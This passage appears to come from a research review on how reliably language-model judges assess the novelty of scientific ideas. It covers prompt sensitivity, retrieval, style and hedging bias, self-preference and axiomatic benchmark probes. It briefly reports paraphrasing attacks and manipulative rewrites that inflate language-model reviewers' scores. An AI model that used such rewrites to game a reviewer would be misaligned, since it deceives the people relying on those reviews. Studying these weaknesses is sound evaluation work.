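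To find out why, the researchers read ten cases in which adding the abstracts changed GPT-5.4's verdict from correct to wrong. In some, the abstracts made a novel paper look derivative. One paper combined two known tools for comparing probability distributions, and its reviewers had praised the combination. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 described the tools as known but their combination as new. When given papers that each contained one of the tools, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination. In other cases, a single paper with a similar framing was enough for GPT-5.4 to reject the idea.

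The abstracts could also make an unoriginal idea look new. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had proposed learning representations of taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 described this as a broad mixture of known components when it judged the idea without the abstracts, but passed it when given them because none of the five papers covered all of it. The prompt defined novelty in relation to "the provided related work", which probably encouraged the judge to treat five abstracts as the whole literature.

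The researchers looked only for harmful changes, so these cases do not show that retrieval does harm overall. Retrieval turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts into wrong ones, but the published scores imply that it also corrected 25 and so barely improved accuracy. It seems to have made this judge more lenient. With the abstracts, GPT-5.4 passed 81 of the novel papers, up from 70, and 8 of the generated ideas, up from none.

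More reasoning did not reliably help either. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to low reduced scores by at most 7 points and usually made little difference. For GPT-5.4, judging single ideas, it raised macro-F1 by 6 points. Schopf and Färber's results are mixed, although they concluded that reasoning models judge novelty consistently better than others. GPT-5 and o3 had the highest macro-F1 scores, at 17.2 and 16.2, but DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, scored 12.3, below the 14.6 of the small and older Llama 3.1 8B. Models also differ in much besides reasoning, so varying the effort of a single model is the better test. Extra reasoning may do little because it cannot reveal earlier work that the judge has not been exposed to.

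### Purpose-built checkers

Sternlicht and colleagues also ran the Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist's search loop, each with Claude Opus 4.6 and with GPT-5.4. The cheapest simple prompt, which used low reasoning effort and no search, beat both systems by 8 to 29 points of macro-F1. With Claude Opus 4.6, these were the results for the 308 ideas in the set that included generated ones:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Total cost |
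|---|---|---|
| Cheapest simple prompt | 85.4 | $2.59 |
| AI Scientist's search loop | 77.2 | $82.05 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 64.2 | $30.66 |

Shahid and colleagues had reported an advantage for their checker, but they tested it on only 32 ideas. The new comparison is much larger, and it is unlikely to be biased against the checker, since four of the checker's six developers also worked on the new study.

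Part of the gap comes from different definitions of novelty. The new study labels work as novel only if it has the originality expected at a top conference, while one new facet is enough for the Idea Novelty Checker. The scores imply that the checker, run with GPT-5.4, passed 142 of the novel papers but also 117 of the 154 generated ideas. The AI Scientist's loop made the opposite error, passing none of the generated ideas and only 23 of the novel papers. The comparison shows that neither system is a good substitute for a conference reviewer, but it doesn't measure how well they find prior work.

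### Are the generated ideas really less novel?

Sternlicht and colleagues did not collect human labels for the generated ideas. The accuracy figures for these ideas therefore rest on their assumption that every generated idea was less novel than every paper in the novel group, and that none would meet the standard of a top conference.

Si and colleagues found that experts rated generated ideas as more novel than human ones, at 5.64 against 4.84 out of 10. This appears to contradict Sternlicht and colleagues' finding, but the two studies compared different kinds of ideas. Si's human participants had ten days to submit an idea, but most thought of one on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The generated ideas were the highest-ranked of thousands produced by a system with access to the literature. Sternlicht and colleagues compared outstanding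 human papers with single, unselected attempts, so the findings can both be true. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) also gives some support to the assumption, since experts in that study preferred research questions from real papers to generated ones.

As a direct check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea in each pair was generated. Most were hard cases, including all 21 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6, the best judge, had not gotten right under the standard prompt. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and judged none of the generated ideas novel.

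This makes widespread mislabelling unlikely, but it relies on the opinion of one professor, who used the same definition of novelty as the judges. The professor may also have sensed which ideas were generated. The comments call one of them "generic" and another "vague", but vagueness doesn't show that an idea is old. The assumption is also riskier when stronger models generate the ideas. With newer models, some judges chose the human paper less than half the time. The researchers treat this as failure by the judges, though some of those ideas may have been good.

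The evidence of instability does not depend on the labels. If a judge picks one idea under one prompt and the other idea under another, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts across prompts on 55.8 per cent of pairs, and relabelling the pairs would change the accuracy figures but not this percentage.

A judge could give different verdicts on the two short prompts and be correct both times, because the idea reviewers would judge novel may not be the one that really is. This is less of a problem when comparing the standard prompt with the short one that doesn't mention reviewers, since both are about novelty itself. GPT-5.4's accuracy differed by 37 points between those two prompts, so its verdicts must have differed on at least 37 per cent of the pairs.

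### Claims that one generator is more novel

Researchers often use an LLM judge to show that a new idea generator beats an older one. Sternlicht and colleagues imitated this by pairing 154 ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with 154 from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did the same with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1. Nobody knew which generator was really more original, so they looked only at whether the result depended on the prompt. This table gives the percentage of pairs in which three of the judges preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5:

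| Judge | Standard prompt | "Judged novel" | "Novel" | "Judged more novel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.7 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 61.7 | 64.3 |

A developer who used Claude Opus 4.6 and the standard prompt could report a win rate of 59.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 52 to 68), which would normally count as a significant advantage. With the prompt in the last column, the win rate is 47.4 per cent (40 to 55) and the advantage disappears. The intervals account for chance variation in the ideas the generators produced, but not for the choice of prompt. Because ties count as failures to win, 47.4 per cent does not mean that the weaker generator won more often.

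Across all six judges and both pairs of generators, changing the prompt altered 13 to 57 per cent of a judge's verdicts. Some of the smaller changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The win rates from GPT judges moved by at most 7 points even though up to a quarter of their verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled. A claim that one generator is more novel is therefore more credible if it holds under several prompts and with judges from more than one company. Many published claims rest on one judge and one prompt, and a modest lead in such a test is weak evidence.

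Averaging across ideas does not help when a pipeline uses the judge as a filter, because each changed verdict determines whether a particular idea is kept or discarded, even if the overall pass rate stays the same.

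## What wording does to a language model's verdict

The wording of an idea can change a judge's verdict, just as the prompt can. A judge might rate "stochastic cohort silencing" as more novel than a plain description of dropout. Researchers could test this directly by rewording an idea without changing its content and measuring the change in its novelty rating, but few have. Most of the evidence comes from comparing ideas that differ in content as well as wording, or from rewording whole papers and measuring their overall ratings.

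### RQ-Bench

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Soumitra Sinhahajari and two colleagues tested judges on research questions, which are shorter than full proposals and don't commit to a method. They built RQ-Bench, a set of 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. All the papers were among the most cited in their subfields and had appeared in a journal or at a conference.

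Language models reconstructed the question behind each paper by picking out the earlier work that had most influenced it, identifying gaps in that work which the paper addressed, and writing a question that linked the gaps to the paper's contributions. Human checkers compared 50 of the questions with their source papers and found that every paper addressed its question. The questions count as human because real researchers pursued them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro worded them.

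Six models then received the influential earlier papers, with instructions to find gaps and write five questions. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated each question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap. They rated every question alone, and then rated the human question and the five generated ones side by side. GPT-5.5 did best of the six generators. This table gives the judges' average ratings for questions scored alone, using GPT-5.5's highest-rated question of the five, and the percentage of cases in which both judges rated that question above the human one:

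| Quality | Human question | GPT-5.5's best | GPT-5.5 wins, scored alone | GPT-5.5 wins, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 2.03 | 2.79 | 38.4% | 46.0% |
| Non-obviousness | 1.55 | 2.08 | 27.2% | 49.1% |
| Addressing a gap | 1.98 | 2.98 | 53.2% | 63.4% |

To check the judges, two experts compared 50 of the human questions with questions from GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. They assessed only non-obviousness, and mostly disagreed with the judges:

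| Evaluator | Preferred the human question | Preferred GPT-5.5's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

### Best of five against one

The judges' results in this comparison are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat each human question. A judge that ranked the six questions at random would put a generated question first 83 per cent of the time (five times in six), so Gemini's 82 per cent doesn't prove that it favours generated questions. The average ratings in the first table have the same problem, since the highest of five noisy ratings will usually be too high.

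Selection cannot explain why the experts preferred the human questions, since taking the best of five should have made the generated questions harder to beat. But the evidence for this preference is weak. Expert 1 chose the human question 39 times and the generated one 7 times, which is very unlikely to be chance. Expert 2 chose the human question 28 times and the generated one 19 times, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

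The experts agreed in 60 per cent of cases. Given how often each expert chose each answer, they would agree about 49 per cent of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.21. Agreement between an expert and a judge ranged from 22 to 40 per cent, within about 4 points of chance. The judges and experts had opposite preferences overall, but a judge's verdict on a particular pair was almost no help in predicting an expert's choice.

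### Narrow questions and the language of gaps

The experts said that many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap without being very original. They also found the questions narrow, often only a small change to an idea in one of the background papers. An example might be "Nobody has tried this published method on long documents, so how well does it work there?" The gap is real, but most readers of the original paper could have spotted it.

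GPT-5.5's largest lead, one point out of 3, was for addressing a gap. Some of that lead may be deserved, because the generators were told to look for gaps. Sinhahajari and colleagues suggest that judges reward wording about gaps and miss deeper aspects of novelty. This is plausible, but they did not test it by writing the same question with and without that wording.

The researchers asked the judges to rate narrowness directly, on a scale from 0 to 3 where lower means broader. The human questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's broadest ones 1.17, so the judges could recognise narrowness when asked about it. The researchers also report that the experts' choices on non-obviousness matched the judges' choices on breadth in 72 and 76 per cent of cases for Expert 1 and in 46 and 50 per cent for Expert 2. A rule that always picked the human question would have matched the experts more often, in 78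 per cent of cases for Expert 1 and 56 per cent for Expert 2.

A change to the generator's prompt gives better evidence. When the researchers removed some restrictive instructions, the narrowness rating of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47. The Gemini judge's originality rating also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90, while its rating for addressing gaps barely changed. The judge apparently rated narrow questions as more original, perhaps because specific details make a question look unfamiliar. In 50 new comparisons, the experts still preferred the human questions, in 62 and 56 per cent of cases.

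### Embedding distance made the same mistake

If generated questions stay too close to the background papers, their embeddings might be expected to lie closer to those papers too. Sinhahajari and colleagues found the opposite. These are average cosine similarities between the questions and the contributions of the background papers, taking the closest paper when there were several:

| Embedding model and number of background papers | Human questions | Six generators |
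|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, one paper | 0.612 | 0.550–0.602 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, several papers | 0.645 | 0.598–0.631 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, one paper | 0.538 | 0.404–0.483 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, several papers | 0.576 | 0.454–0.538 |

A score based on distance from these papers would therefore rank the human questions as the least novel, the reverse of the experts' preference. This may be because a broad question uses the central terms of its field, while a narrow one adds details that move its embedding away. The reconstruction may also have contributed, since it began from gaps in these same papers and could have kept some of their vocabulary. Requiring both a high rating from a judge and a large embedding distance would not have corrected the judges' error, because the generated questions scored higher on both.

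### The same idea in different styles

RQ-Bench cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the human and generated questions also differ in content. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the content fixed in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They had a language model rewrite 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers, each in several styles, including verbose, grandiose, overconfident and emphatic about its novelty. Judges then rated each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

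The researchers measured sensitivity to style as the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled version and an ordinary paraphrase. (Their formula also includes a plain version's score, but it cancels out.) The difference averaged 0.57 points across four general-purpose judges and was largest for clarity (1.19) and feasibility (0.70). A verbose text may be less clear, so a change in the clarity score is not always a mistake.

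Ji and colleagues don't give a separate figure for novelty. If the published averages all cover the same judges and settings, novelty, significance and rigour together averaged about 0.31, so novelty ratings were probably less sensitive to style than the overall figure suggests. Absolute differences also include random variation between answers and don't show whether a style raised or lowered the score.

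Small changes in scores can affect which ideas a pipeline keeps. Restyling changed 4.6 per cent of the top 5 ideas and 15.9 per cent of the top 30, or nearly five places in 30. A few of these changes may have been justified, because some rewrites altered the idea itself. Two annotators judged that 93 per cent of 320 rewrites preserved the substance, but only 87.5 per cent of those in the most promotional style did.

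The published scores imply that giving the judges papers retrieved for each idea reduced their average sensitivity to style from 0.73 to 0.32. But the judges also became worse at recognising real differences in quality. They scored the stronger of two versions higher in 54 per cent of comparisons without the papers and in only 44 per cent with them, counting ties as failures. The papers may simply have made the scores more uniform.

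Asking the judges to allow for style did not reduce their sensitivity to it, which averaged 0.58. Labelling each text's style for them with a separately trained model reduced that sensitivity only to 0.50, but raised how often they chose a strong idea in plain language over a weak one in persuasive language from 55 to 90 per cent.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* reports one of the few tests that change only the format of ideas and measure the effect on novelty verdicts. Sternlicht and colleagues recast abstracts as short plans with two fields, purpose and mechanism, which removed much of the persuasive language. On single ideas, half of them generated, this lowered GPT-5.4's macro-F1 by 8.2 points and GPT-5.2's by 6.3. The other four judges' scores changed by at most 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The two GPT models may have relied partly on presentation, but the short plans may also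 have left out useful details.

### Confidence and hedging

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested confident language on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident version and a hedged one, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six models reviewed both. This table gives the percentage of papers for which each version received the higher overall rating:

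| Reviewer | Confident version | Hedged version | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 39 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 55 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 26 |

With an acceptance threshold of 4.5 out of 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21 per cent of the papers in the confident version but not the hedged one. The reverse was true for 2.8 per cent.

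Wording affects the scores mostly because hedging lowers them. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, such as "may" and "suggests", compared with 1.5 in the original papers. The confident versions differed much less from the originals, with 3.2 words such as "clearly" per 1,000, compared with 1.9. All six reviewers rated the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. In a further test, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three reviewers tested, while removing the confident words had a smaller effect.

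Some of the penalty may be reasonable, since "may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "improves accuracy". The hedged versions also scored lowest on an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals. Whatever the cause, an idea generator that qualifies its claims carefully could lose a comparison to one that does not, even if both propose the same thing.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found no significant preference for native-like English. To check that their rewrites differed enough to reveal a preference, they told the reviewers to give substantial weight to style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other.

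These are overall ratings of full papers, so the effect on novelty ratings could be larger or smaller. In the written reviews, comments on presentation improved most, but the confident versions also received more favourable comments on methodology, theory and contribution.

### Length and vocabulary

The elaboration bias that Domanti and colleagues found in ratings of short answers may not extend to full papers. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written papers with papers written by language models. The reviewing model scored the generated papers higher, although they were shorter and had shorter sentences. Extra detail may help a one-line answer that would otherwise seem bare, while a full paper already has plenty.

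The generated papers also used longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Distinct words made up 43 per cent of their text, compared with 26 per cent for the human papers. Part of that difference comes from length, because a longer text repeats more of its words. The comparison cannot show whether technical vocabulary raises a score, because so many features varied together.

It is therefore still unclear whether a judge that doesn't search would recognize an existing idea under a new name like "stochastic cohort silencing". Liu and colleagues reworded existing ideas in new terms, and several checks matched most of them to the original paper, but those checks had that paper in a small pool. A judge working from memory would have to recall the original idea without being shown it.

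### Preference for text like their own

Li and colleagues compared 100 human papers submitted to ICLR with 100 that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. The models ran no experiments, so the generated papers contained predicted results. A DeepSeek reviewer nevertheless scored the generated paper higher in 66 per cent of pairs and the human paper higher in 26 per cent. Reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern, so a reviewer's preference for its own model family cannot fully explain the result.

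Human annotators judged the human paper better in 57 per cent of comparisons and the generated one better in 33 per cent. They saw only 15 pairs, chosen because the reviewer's scores differed most. The reviewer is most likely to have overrated the generated paper in these pairs, so its disagreement with the annotators is probably smaller across the full set.

Polishing human-written papers separates the effect of style from that of authorship more cleanly. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a language model reworded 40 per cent of the text. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a larger average increase of 0.45 points out of 10 when language models rewrote 60 papers, but that average includes some rewrites intended to manipulate the reviewer. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that superficial edits raised the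 overall score of 36 per cent of papers, though scores also vary between reviews of an unchanged text.

Paraphrasing that preserves meaning can raise language-model reviewers' scores much further. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) found that it raised the average score of papers with low initial scores from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4 on a ten-point scale.

Some evidence suggests that models give higher scores to their own wording than to other models' wording. In Kaneko's tests, scores rose more when the same model wrote and reviewed the paraphrase. The difference was clear for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but slight for Gemini 2.5. In RQ-Bench, any such preference was small. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's questions above those from their own model. The Gemini judge rated Gemini's questions 0.13 points above DeepSeek's for originality, but the DeepSeek judge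 also rated Gemini's higher, by 0.05. A general preference for machine-written prose cannot easily explain the RQ-Bench results either, because a language model had also worded the human questions.

Rewriting by language models also makes papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting. An embedding-based measure would therefore have shown less variety among the rewritten papers, even though the language-model reviewers scored them higher than the originals.

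## Do scores change when the earlier literature changes?

Rewording a paper does not change how novel it is, so its score should stay about the same. Adding a copy of the paper to the reference pool makes it redundant, so its score should fall. Liu and Zhai built their benchmark around changes to the pool, so they only need to know whether a given change should raise or lower a paper's score, not how novel the paper is.

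Tests that need no expert labels are appealing because experts often cannot supply them. In *Evaluating Research Novelty Detection*, Amplayo, Hwang and Song (2019) showed four senior graduate students pairs of similar papers, one from the 2011 meeting of a computational linguistics conference and one from the 2016 meeting, without the dates. The students picked the 2016 paper as more novel in 42.5 per cent of cases and the 2011 paper in 8.5 per cent, and had no idea in the other 49 per cent. Amplayo and colleagues therefore used publication dates in place of labels, as Lin and colleagues later did when they tested RAG-Novelty. But papers from different years can also differ in subject, style and quality. Liu and Zhai compare each paper only with itself, so these differences cannot affect their result.

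### Three axioms

An axiom here is a property that any reasonable novelty score should have by definition. Let S(P, L) be the score of paper P against pool L.

*Redundancy* means that the score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper. In the simplest case, someone adds a copy of the paper:

S(P, L with a copy of P) < S(P, L)

*Relevance* means that the score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant. A paper on drug discovery should look newer beside papers on video analysis than beside other papers on drug discovery:

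S(P, papers on a distant topic) > S(P, L)

*Temporality* means that the score should fall as the pool moves later in time, because other researchers gradually cover the same ground:

S(P, older papers) > S(P, newer papers)

The redundancy axiom is the hardest to dispute. The temporality axiom depends on an assumption about how fields develop, which may hold on average but fail for a particular paper.

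### Probes and pass rates

Liu and Zhai chose ten topics in AI research, including code generation, drug discovery and medical image analysis, and sampled 100 papers from each. A paper's ordinary pool consists of earlier papers on the same topic. In each *probe*, they make one change to that pool and score the paper again.

The redundancy probes add an exact copy of the paper, or a language model's paraphrase of it, to the pool. A harder probe splits the paper into about seven claims, rewords them, and appends some to the abstracts of other papers in the pool, one claim per abstract, starting with the most similar. The relevance probes replace the pool with papers on another topic or remove the works the paper cites. For temporality, Liu and Zhai sort the pool by date and divide it into four windows of equal size. They also collect an equally large set of papers that appeared just after the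 one being scored.

A paper passes a probe if its score moves in the required direction, and a system's pass rate is the share of papers that pass. An unchanged score counts as a failure. A system that gave random scores with many decimal places would pass about half the time, while one that gave every paper a 7 would never pass. A rate below 50 per cent can therefore mean that scores seldom change rather than that they usually move the wrong way.

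The table gives pass rates in per cent. Two of the methods appear here for the first time. SemNovel adds up a paper's distances to its nearest predecessors on a two-dimensional map of the literature, and ARC compares only keywords and titles. The AI Scientist's check covers only three of the ten topics because of its cost.

| System | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims, scattered | Distant topic | Cited works removed | Oldest window against next | Later papers against newest window |
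|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-text distance | 100 | 99 | 66 | 100 | 58 | 73 | 42 |
| Relative Neighbor Density | 100 | 97 | 53 | 99 | 79 | 59 | 36 |
| SemNovel | 43 | 40 | 51 | 6 | 42 | 58 | 55 |
| Local outlier factor on titles | 52 | 50 | – | 65 | 45 | 51 | 50 |
| NovAScore | 73 | 49 | 43 | 45 | 37 | 31 | 31 |
| AI Scientist's check | 70 | 73 | 50 | 90 | 64 | 60 | 40 |
| RAG-Novelty | 28 | 26 | 24 | 29 | 23 | 27 | 17 |
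| ARC | 100 | 60 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

SemNovel's 6 per cent pass rate on the distant-topic probe is partly an artefact. It is designed for 36 million documents, but the benchmark has fewer than 2,000 papers per topic, and the map changes whenever the pool of papers changes. When Liu and Zhai held the map fixed, SemNovel passed this probe at least 99 per cent of the time. The title-based score also did better on the relevance probes under similar conditions, but it still missed many paraphrases.

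ARC excludes any earlier paper whose similarity is below 0.25, so nearly every paper gets the maximum score of 1 even before the earlier literature is changed. Removing relevant papers cannot raise that score, and scattering a few reworded claims across the earlier literature seldom lowers it.

An earlier version of the benchmark, with eight axioms and four systems, also tested combinations of systems. The best single system passed 71.5 per cent of the probes, and a fixed weighted average of all four passed 75.8 per cent. Choosing separate weights for each probe raised this to 90.1 per cent, which suggests that the systems have different weaknesses. But choosing those weights requires already knowing how the pool has changed, so this method could not be used to score a new idea.

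### A pass can hide a small change

Nearest-text distance nearly always passes the paraphrase probe, but a pass shows only that the score fell, not that it fell far enough. The average paper was 0.230 from its nearest predecessor, and the paraphrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.903 to their originals, a distance of about 0.10. A paper could therefore keep roughly 40 per cent of its novelty score after a full paraphrase of it was added to the pool. These were ordinary paraphrases that could keep technical names, so heavier rewording would probably leave the score even higher.

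Scattered claims have even less effect. The average distance fell from 0.230 to 0.211 with a quarter of the claims in the pool, and only to 0.206 with all of them, so a paper whose every claim had already appeared kept 90 per cent of its original score. This is because the score depends only on the nearest abstract, and each additional claim went into a less similar abstract, which was less likely to be the nearest. For the same reason, almost all of the system's failures on the quarter-coverage probe were ties.

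Relative Neighbor Density makes a more serious error. Liu and Zhai compared spreading all of a paper's claims across several earlier abstracts with putting them all into one. The paper should look more novel in the first case, because at least the combination is new. Nearest-text distance ranked the two cases correctly for 69 per cent of papers. Relative Neighbor Density did so for only 7 per cent and reversed the order for 60 per cent. It averages over many neighbours, so small changes to several of them lower the score more than a large change to one. A generator that restated a single paper could therefore score higher than one that combined several.

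### Judges that barely use the pool

Adding an exact copy of a paper to the earlier literature lowered the paper's RAG-Novelty score in 28 per cent of cases, raised it in 19 per cent and left it the same in 53 per cent. The prompt explains much of this, because it gives the judge only the retrieved papers' average similarity to the new paper and their average date. The judge never reads the copy, and one copy among ten retrieved papers changes the averages only slightly. In the form that Liu and Zhai tested, the prompt also labels a higher average similarity as "better", although higher similarity suggests less novelty. A different language model also often left the score unchanged, so a stronger judge is unlikely to fix the problem without a new prompt.

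The AI Scientist's check reads the retrieved abstracts, but adding an exact copy of the paper to the earlier literature still raised the score for 30 per cent of papers. NovAScore should fall to about zero when the pool contains every claim in a paper, yet it rose in 14 per cent of cases and stayed the same in 13 per cent. Random variation probably explains some of these errors, because each case relied on one run of a small, cheap model. Stronger models might make fewer errors.

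The test may also cause part of the failure. If a language-model judge learned in training that a method is old, deleting the papers about it from the pool will not make the method look new. The benchmark draws on an archive that ends in July 2025, so later models were probably trained on many of its papers. Embedding distances are less affected because they compare the paper directly with the papers in the pool.

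The pairwise tournament by Si, Yang and Hashimoto needed a separate test because it produces a ranking. Liu and Zhai entered each paper with its 19 nearest neighbours, then added a copy of that paper. On code generation, the paper's rank fell in 71 per cent of cases when they added the copy and in 73 per cent when they added an unrelated paper. The other two topics gave similar results, so the rank probably fell because there was an extra competitor, whatever that competitor contained.

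OpenNovelty, which is required to quote the earlier work it relies on, did best on scattered claims. It attributed 76 to 78 per cent of them to the papers where Liu and Zhai had planted them. The test covered only 50 papers on each of two topics, because each report takes about half a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). This result isn't directly comparable with the 66 per cent for nearest-text distance, which was tested on whether the score fell, not on whether it named the source.

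### Why later literature defeats every system

Five years after a successful paper appears, its main idea may be common knowledge. Liu and Zhai therefore expect the paper to score as less novel when compared with papers published just after it than with papers published just before it. SemNovel passed this probe most often, at 55 per cent, and even that small advantage depended on redrawing its map for each pool of comparison papers. No other system passed more than half the time.

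The pass rates may be low because the later papers came too soon. They covered a median of only 232 days, and at least one of them cited the paper being scored in just 22 per cent of cases. But the pass rates did not improve much when Liu and Zhai kept only the cases with a citation. Nearest-text distance passed in 48 per cent of them and Relative Neighbor Density in 51 per cent. The AI Scientist's check passed in 58 per cent, but that figure is based on only 24 papers.

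A likelier explanation is that these systems measure resemblance, and a paper resembles its successors about as much as its predecessors. Topics and vocabulary drift over the years, so old papers look distant from a new one, which is enough to pass some of the probes on earlier windows. Later papers look distant for the same reason. Later authors also describe their own contributions and treat the earlier idea as background. An abstract that begins "Using dropout, we train" does not repeat the proposal that introduced dropout, so a system that looks for restated claims will not find a match.

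This failure matters little for a filter that compares new ideas with existing papers, since later papers would not be in its pool. It matters more when an idea has become so familiar that nobody restates it. A generator could propose such an idea in full, and the recent literature might contain no text similar enough to show that the idea is old.

### Overlap that real reviewers noticed

Planted copies are easy to control but artificial. To find real cases, Liu and Zhai searched reviews of 8,294 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023 for complaints that an idea was too close to a particular earlier work. A language model extracted 563 pairs of a submission and the earlier work its reviewer named. In 353 of them, the submission had not cited that work. Liu and Zhai took the 197 pairs whose earlier work was already in their collections and checked whether adding that work to the pool lowered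 the submission's score.

| System | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-text distance | 50 | 147 | 0 |
| Relative Neighbor Density | 67 | 126 | 4 |
| NovAScore | 47 | 103 | 47 |

Nearest-text distance passed the test on only 25 per cent of the pairs. In the other 147, the pool already held a paper at least as close as the one the reviewer named. Some of these ties may be reasonable, because a second precursor adds little if the pool already contains the same idea. But reviewers often object to overlap in one component, such as a training method, and distance between whole abstracts would be a poor way to find that overlap when the two papers use the component for very different purposes.

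Errors in the pairs cannot explain a result this low. A language model audited 50 of them and judged that 86 per cent contained a genuine dispute and named the right work. If that share holds for all 197, about 169 are sound. Even if every pass were among those, nearest-text distance would have a pass rate of only 30 per cent on them.

Most of the earlier works in the test were also well cited, which should have made the overlap easier to find. The pools contained only AI papers on a few topics, whereas a scorer that searches millions of papers would have many more candidates to sort through. The benchmark does not measure how these systems would perform in history or chemistry, where authors may describe their contributions quite differently.

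### When quality passes for novelty

A different system does better in tests based on reviewers' ratings. Liu and Zhai took 100 ICLR papers that reviewers had rated high for technical novelty and 100 they had rated low, and did the same for empirical novelty, using only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. They compared the ratings with each system's scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

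RAG-Novelty usually does not respond to an exact copy of the paper, yet it had the highest correlation with the technical ratings, at 0.69, and an AUROC of 0.89 for separating high ratings from low ones. The other seven systems had correlations of 0.18 or lower. Nearest-text distance, which passes almost every copy and paraphrase probe, had a correlation of 0.06.

To test what RAG-Novelty's scores depend on, Liu and Zhai gave the judge each paper with the retrieval summary of a different paper. The correlation fell only from 0.69 to 0.68, so the judge must have based its ratings almost entirely on the paper's own title and abstract and whatever it had learned in training.

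Those ratings also predicted whether the conference had accepted a paper, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for the AI Scientist's check. In the technical sample, the conference had accepted 88 of the 100 papers rated high and rejected 99 of the 100 rated low. Sorting the papers by these decisions alone would give an AUROC of about 0.94, higher than that of any system in the test.

RAG-Novelty's correlation vanished among accepted papers alone. This fits the idea that it was measuring quality, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the group rated high. Their ratings varied so little that ranking them would have been difficult even with a good novelty score. The swapped summaries are better evidence that the system wasn't using the literature it retrieved.

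The judge might have recognised famous papers, since reviews from 2022 and 2023 are probably in its training data. To test this, Liu and Zhai had GPT-5-mini estimate each paper's chance of acceptance. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the original abstract and 0.85 with a thorough paraphrase, and it correctly identified the conference for only about 1 per cent of papers. It seems to have relied on signs of quality in the content, although a paper in the training data can influence a model even if the model can't identify where it appeared.

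Reviewers' ratings reward such a judge partly because the review form asked about two things at once. Wu and colleagues quote the scale, whose heading was "Technical Novelty and Significance". Their data on 3,500 papers show how closely it followed the conference's decisions:

| Rating | Description, abridged | Papers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither significant nor novel | 60 | 0% |
| 2 | Only marginally significant or novel | 1,998 | 14% |
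| 3 | Significant and somewhat new | 1,349 | 56% |
| 4 | Significant and absent from earlier work | 93 | 94% |

This scale has no suitable rating for an idea that is completely new but unimportant. It is reasonable for the ratings to be somewhat linked to acceptance, because conferences want novel papers, but the scale's wording means they also reflect importance. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues found the results section so useful for predicting the ratings. Good results make a paper look significant, even though they are weak evidence of whether someone has already proposed the method.

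Any benchmark built from these ratings has the same problem. Schopf and Färber average the technical and empirical ratings and convert them to their own five-point scale, which describes novelty but not significance. A judge that follows the new descriptions will therefore lose marks whenever reviewers gave a high rating for importance. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* criticises acceptance decisions as a coarse substitute that mixes in other qualities, but its own labels still depend partly on those qualities.

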